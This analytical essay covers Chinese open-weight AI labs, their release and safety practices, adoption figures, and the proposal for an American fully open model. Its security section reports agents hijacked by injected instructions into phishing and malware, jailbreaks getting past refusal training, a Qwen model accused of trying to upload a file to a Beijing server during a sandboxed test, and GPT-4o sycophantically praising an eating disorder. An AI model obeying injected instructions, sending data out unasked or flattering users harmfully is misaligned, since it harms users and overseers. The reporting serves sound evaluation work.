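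These accounts suggest a reason for M2's release that ChinaTalk did not state. MiniMax relies on its companion app for income, so it gives up little income by publishing a coding model and may gain some of the reputation that Li talked about. It would give up more by publishing its video generator, which it kept closed. This is only an inference, since ChinaTalk had no MiniMax engineer or executive to ask.

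MiniMax also warned in its prospectus that many open-source licences are untested in court, and that courts might read them in ways that restrict what the company can sell. ChinaTalk wondered whether companies would start using vague licences against each other. The risk grows when developers write their own terms, as Moonshot did for K2. A company that builds on someone else's weights may not know what such terms mean until a court rules.

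### Safety as Li described it

Li told Lambert that Z.ai released its models several hours after finishing them. In that time the team ran its evaluations, prepared the benchmark results and perhaps a technical blog post, and then published the weights. Partners sometimes got only two or three hours' notice, when they might be asleep. Li would have liked a week for marketing reasons, so that hosting companies and coding tools could get ready.

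A few hours leave little time for thorough safety tests, and Li mentioned none. Lambert said "I love it", and the hosts did not ask what the evaluation covered. This was a missed opportunity, because Li ran evaluation, had studied AI safety at MIT and could have answered directly.

The question mattered because Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and to define which risks would be intolerable. ChinaTalk noted in January that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and that it presented itself to investors as the one major Chinese developer that cared deeply about safety as foreigners understand it. The article did not compare this with what Li had said on ChinaTalk's podcast two months earlier.

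Schneider asked about people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Li had read OpenAI's account of training its models to discourage this and said colleagues discussed such news. But Li said Z.ai was "not there yet" and had to catch up with the best closed models. It could work on dependence once it had a model as good as GPT-5. Li added that a model's behaviour can change dramatically between versions, so work on the current version would soon be out of date.

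That second argument is weak. Z.ai also has to redo its coding and role-play training as its models change, and it does so because customers pay for the result. Role-play is one of the uses most likely to make people attached to a model, and Z.ai had just trained GLM-4.6 to show more emotion in character. MiniMax has an even stronger commercial reason not to address the problem. In its prospectus, it looks forward to a "'Her'-style moment" when everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them, a reference to a film about a man who falls in love with his software. MiniMax does acknowledge in the prospectus that misuse of companions could create legal risks for shareholders.

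When Lambert asked about longer-term fears, Li talked about jobs. Li said programmers and data analysts were the most afraid because they used the strongest tools and could see them doing their work. Most other people knew only chatbots like DeepSeek's, which helped them write or translate and did not seem likely to replace them. Li thought Chinese society found AI more valuable than frightening because the models still made things up and ignored instructions, although ChinaTalk advertised the episode as covering "the prevalence of AI pessimism in China". Lambert pointed out that many people in the United States take job losses for granted and worry about much worse outcomes. Li knew those arguments from MIT but did not say they influenced anything at Z.ai.

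### The GLM-5.3 delay

Ten months later, on 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying it would publish them in about two weeks, after safety assessments and work on the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

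The reason was GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, but this was still far above the 24.4 percent of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company can only have been partly surprised, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

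In its statement on X, Z.ai argued that an open world "must also have an open shield", meaning that the volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong defensive tools as much as large companies do. In a recent example that supported this argument, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. Z.ai also acknowledged in the statement that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

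The delay also helped Z.ai commercially. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the model was at first available only through the coding plan, with the API to follow and the weights last. For two weeks, Z.ai could sell its best model without competition from other hosts, and its partners had more time to prepare than the week Li had wanted in 2025. The safety reason could still be true, but the delay probably did little harm to Z.ai's business.

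Z.ai released the weights on time. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August, while noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the files to 25 August. The licence is almost the same as the MIT licence, except that a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to the model as a service. This is an odd safety measure, because it applies to the biggest cloud companies, which have their own security teams and would be Z.ai's strongest competitors as hosts, but exempts all smaller companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause, and by 2 September it had nearly five times as many downloads as the full model.

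Z.ai's safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model as it worked and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights, so anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access, but Z.ai had already acknowledged the weakness they describe.

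The model card lists GLM-5.3's scores in detail but gives no results from the two-week safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai tested or whether the evaluation led it to change the model. GLM-5.3 came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which put Z.ai past the stage at which Li had said it could address emotional dependence, but the protections it announced with the model were about hacking.

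## Nathan Lambert on Qwen, American adoption and the case for a US open model

Li Zixuan told ChinaTalk that an American company unwilling to use a Chinese API might still run a Chinese model on its own machines. In May 2025, five months before that interview, Lambert had described companies that refused to run Chinese models even on their own machines.

In ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, Lambert said open models were the best they had ever been, largely because of DeepSeek and Qwen. Their licences were also much freer than those of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, the main American open models at the time. But he kept hearing of medium-sized businesses that would not allow a Chinese model on their servers. They worried about "information hazards" and about the code a model might run once it had tools. Sometimes the only explanation was that an IT officer had said no. Lambert called adoption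 "very subdued" and did not expect this to change while the trade war lasted.

Hosting a model privately protects a company's data, but an agentic model can still run code inside the company's network, and nobody can read billions of weights to check for hidden behaviour. Lambert thought the fear of such behaviour was probably reasonable for future models. He said existing models "don't really have PRC influence" because companies had trained them months earlier, when Beijing was only starting to pay attention.

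Companies that ruled out Chinese models had few good alternatives. Llama 4 had flopped, Gemma models were small, and Lambert said his own institute's models were about a generation behind Llama. Schneider concluded that people were happy to tinker with Chinese models but nervous about building a business on them. All of this rested on anecdotes, and Lambert builds American open models for a living, so he was especially likely to notice demand for them.

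Lambert also said AI safety advocates "spent their political capital too early". In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, made it praise users for almost anything, including an eating disorder. Lambert thought the public would have taken warnings about this more seriously if advocates had not raised the alarm in 2023, after which nothing bad happened for 18 months. He cited no polls or failed bills to support this. He had also just said that regulation requires crises and lawsuits, and if that is true, staying quiet in 2023 would have gained the advocates little.

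### Why developers build on Qwen

Developers often train an open model further on their own data to make a derivative. They need a starting model that fits their hardware and a licence that their lawyers will accept. Meta met the first need in 2023 with Llama models in several sizes that suited the chips researchers commonly had. Alibaba also offered Qwen in several sizes, with simpler licences. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, an essay Lambert published in August 2025, adds that researchers used Qwen for most of their work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, because it was strong at mathematics and code. Later teams then have a reason to use Qwen too, so that they can compare their results with earlier papers.

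ChinaTalk explained little of this and published nothing on Qwen as full as its article on K2. Its main piece on Alibaba was a guest column, Afra Wang's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, about a speech that chief executive Eddie Wu gave in September 2025. Wu said AI would first learn from humans, then use tools to act for them, and finally improve itself using raw data from the physical world until it surpassed humans. Wang argued that no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. The industry had avoided grand visions since 2020, when Jack Ma criticised regulators and the stock market listing of his company Ant collapsed.

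Schneider was more sceptical in his introduction. He thought Wu seemed sincere, but that the jump in Alibaba's share price, driven by its cloud growth and spending plans, probably explained the new tone better than a change of belief did.

Wu also said that Alibaba Cloud would be "the Android of the AI age". TechNode (2025) reported this as a strategy of keeping Qwen open source, alongside a plan to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on infrastructure over three years. The strategy fits the spending plan because Alibaba can give away Qwen and sell the computing that runs it, much as Google gives away Android and earns money from the services around it. But only Android's base is open, and Alibaba was already keeping its most capable models, the Max line, closed. The column did not discuss what the comparison meant for future releases.

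### How much people use Chinese models

The most detailed figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models using three measures of adoption.

| Measure | Finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | By March 2026, 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones | A company can download a model once and use it for years, while automated tests download the same one repeatedly |
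| New derivatives on Hugging Face | Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026 | Derivatives that companies keep private |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models | China's share of open-model use rose from 2.8 to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026 | Private use, and any model outside each month's top ten |

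Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, about ten weeks after the May episode. That lead depends on Alibaba's Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All the other Chinese companies together had about 210 million, less than half of Llama's 476 million.

Qwen's lead in downloads is also mostly in small models. About three-quarters of all downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and popular in automated software tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47 percent of downloads.

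Lambert and Brand compare larger models more fairly by dividing each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model would make the top ten. Kimi K2 Thinking stayed around 1, but its successor K2.5 climbed from 1.64 after a week to 9.55 after 90 days. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never reached 1, but GLM-5 scored 20.21 after a month. MiniMax-M2.1 started at 4.16 and fell to 0.78. The companies ChinaTalk covered most closely had small shares of total downloads, though Moonshot and Z.ai were gaining quickly by early 2026.

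"Very subdued" did not describe developers in general well even when Lambert said it, because Qwen already accounted for about 40 percent of new derivatives in May 2025. His claim about cautious businesses could still be right, because none of these measures shows a user's country or distinguishes a bank from a student. Chinese models can dominate research and hobby projects while IT officers at medium-sized companies keep rejecting them.

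The success of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, is some evidence that they did. By May 2026 the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, had 37.8 million downloads, against 4.4 million for the most popular Qwen model in its size class. Companies may have been waiting for an American model they could run themselves. OpenAI's fame could also explain much of that success, and the model had few recent competitors in its size class, where the runner-up was an old model from the French company Mistral.

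Users of Chinese models generally give up some capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month gap between DeepSeek V4 and the US frontier in April 2026. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) credits open weights with letting Chinese models catch up in adoption despite such a gap.

### What security tests have found

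In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models, including the original R1, and four American ones. One test covered hijacking, in which an attacker tries to slip an agent malicious instructions that divert it from the user's task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' training to refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

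The companies that worried about tool use therefore had reason to worry, although CAISI measured the risk that outsiders could take over a poorly defended model. Its published findings do not cover deliberate sabotage by the developer, which would be much harder to rule out. In Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Lambert wrote that there would never be proof that Chinese models could not leave vulnerabilities in code, though he thought they were very unlikely to do so in the near future. There would be no such proof for an American model with secret training data either.

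CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Almost four months after R1's release, Lambert said that Chinese models did not really have state influence. He may have been thinking of sabotage, but political censorship is also state influence, and Schneider had pointed out in January that Chinese regulators tested for it.

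CAISI has a political role. The American AI Action Plan called for it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, a gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to be a matter of presentation. A bigger limitation is that CAISI tested DeepSeek, while most new derivatives are built on Qwen.

The incident closest to what the IT officers feared involved Qwen. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere accused an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, of trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers. One incident does not show intent, since training on many code examples written for Alibaba's cloud might produce the same behaviour by accident. Either way, a company would be protected if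 it blocked its agents from contacting unknown servers.

### An American DeepSeek

In his July 2025 post, Lambert proposed that Americans build an alternative within two years, a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1. Its developers would publish the training data, code and logs along with the weights, so outsiders could examine how they had made it. Lambert estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. ChinaTalk's host, Schneider, and two of its January guests, Brundage and Xu, had commented on drafts of the proposal, which the podcast then promoted.

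ChinaTalk discussed it that month in the first episode of the series "Overfit", with Lambert and the writer Jasmine Sun. Schneider promises in the episode notes to explain "why Nathan just needs $100m to take on Deepseek". That figure is the low end of Lambert's range.

On 4 August the proposal became the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. It called for at least one American laboratory focused on open models, with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. Lambert counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models equalled or beat the best American one. He wanted models of 200 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, plus smaller versions for phones and ordinary computers, and he wanted the first within 6 to 12 months. A later version of The ATOM Project's website calls for several laboratories.

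Lambert's main argument for a US open model was about research. Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and American companies built an industry on it. Lambert feared that the next such idea would come from people working with Chinese models, because those were the best models whose inner workings researchers could study. He also worried that without a US open model, a few American companies would control a technology as indispensable as electricity.

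The $100 million figure makes the project sound cheaper than it is. Slashdot gives it as Lambert's minimum for access to 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the rental price at the time, it would rent them for about seven months. That might be enough to train one strong model, but a lab that has to keep up with DeepSeek needs chips every year, as well as staff. The top of Lambert's range, $500 million over two years, comes to $2.85 per chip-hour and is much more realistic.

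Lambert doubted that the project would happen. He called the chances "diminishing, minute" and wrote that it was "fighting gravity" because the big companies would win. Even if the model succeeded, it would be unclear who would pay for the next one, since a developer that publishes everything also shows its competitors how to build the model.

Safety is a more serious objection, since nobody can recall published weights. Lambert replied that isolating AI would be much harder than isolating nuclear weapons, so society has to build defences that assume everyone has it. His argument was easier to accept in July 2025, when the best fully open models were only catching up with the original GPT-4, than after the release of GLM-5.3, which is good at hacking. But GLM-5.3 also helps his case, because if Chinese companies publish such models anyway, American companies cannot keep the capability out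 of circulation by holding back their own.

### Open models in late 2026

In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen's model card describes it as the first open release of a Max-class model. The open version accepts only text, while the paid one also accepts images and video. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, its licence requires the largest users to credit Qwen, and companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or building coding assistants on it need a separate agreement. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B with all its features under Apache 2.0.

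The exception lasted one generation. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, though Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the company promised smaller versions soon. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced one of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, also under Apache 2.0. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed probably hurts Alibaba's popularity little, because the company gives away the sizes that most developers download and charges for a model that few of them could run.

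Not every Chinese company is following Alibaba. In the same week, らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026) listed MiniMax's 2.74-trillion-parameter M4 among the new open models.

American developers have released more open models since Lambert's appeal. OpenAI's gpt-oss came out the day after the ATOM essay, too soon for the essay to have caused it. Lambert's institute released Olmo 3, a fully open family of models, in November 2025. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super followed in early 2026 and scored 19.38 on Lambert and Brand's measure after two weeks, nearly as high as gpt-oss-120b.

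These models showed demand for American weights but did not close the gap. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, NVIDIA's open models had 30.7 million downloads and those from Lambert's institute had 14.8 million, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February alone. Gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super also have well under 200 billion parameters, the minimum the ATOM essay gave for competing at the frontier. Lambert's two-year deadline for a fully open model of DeepSeek's size ends in July 2027.
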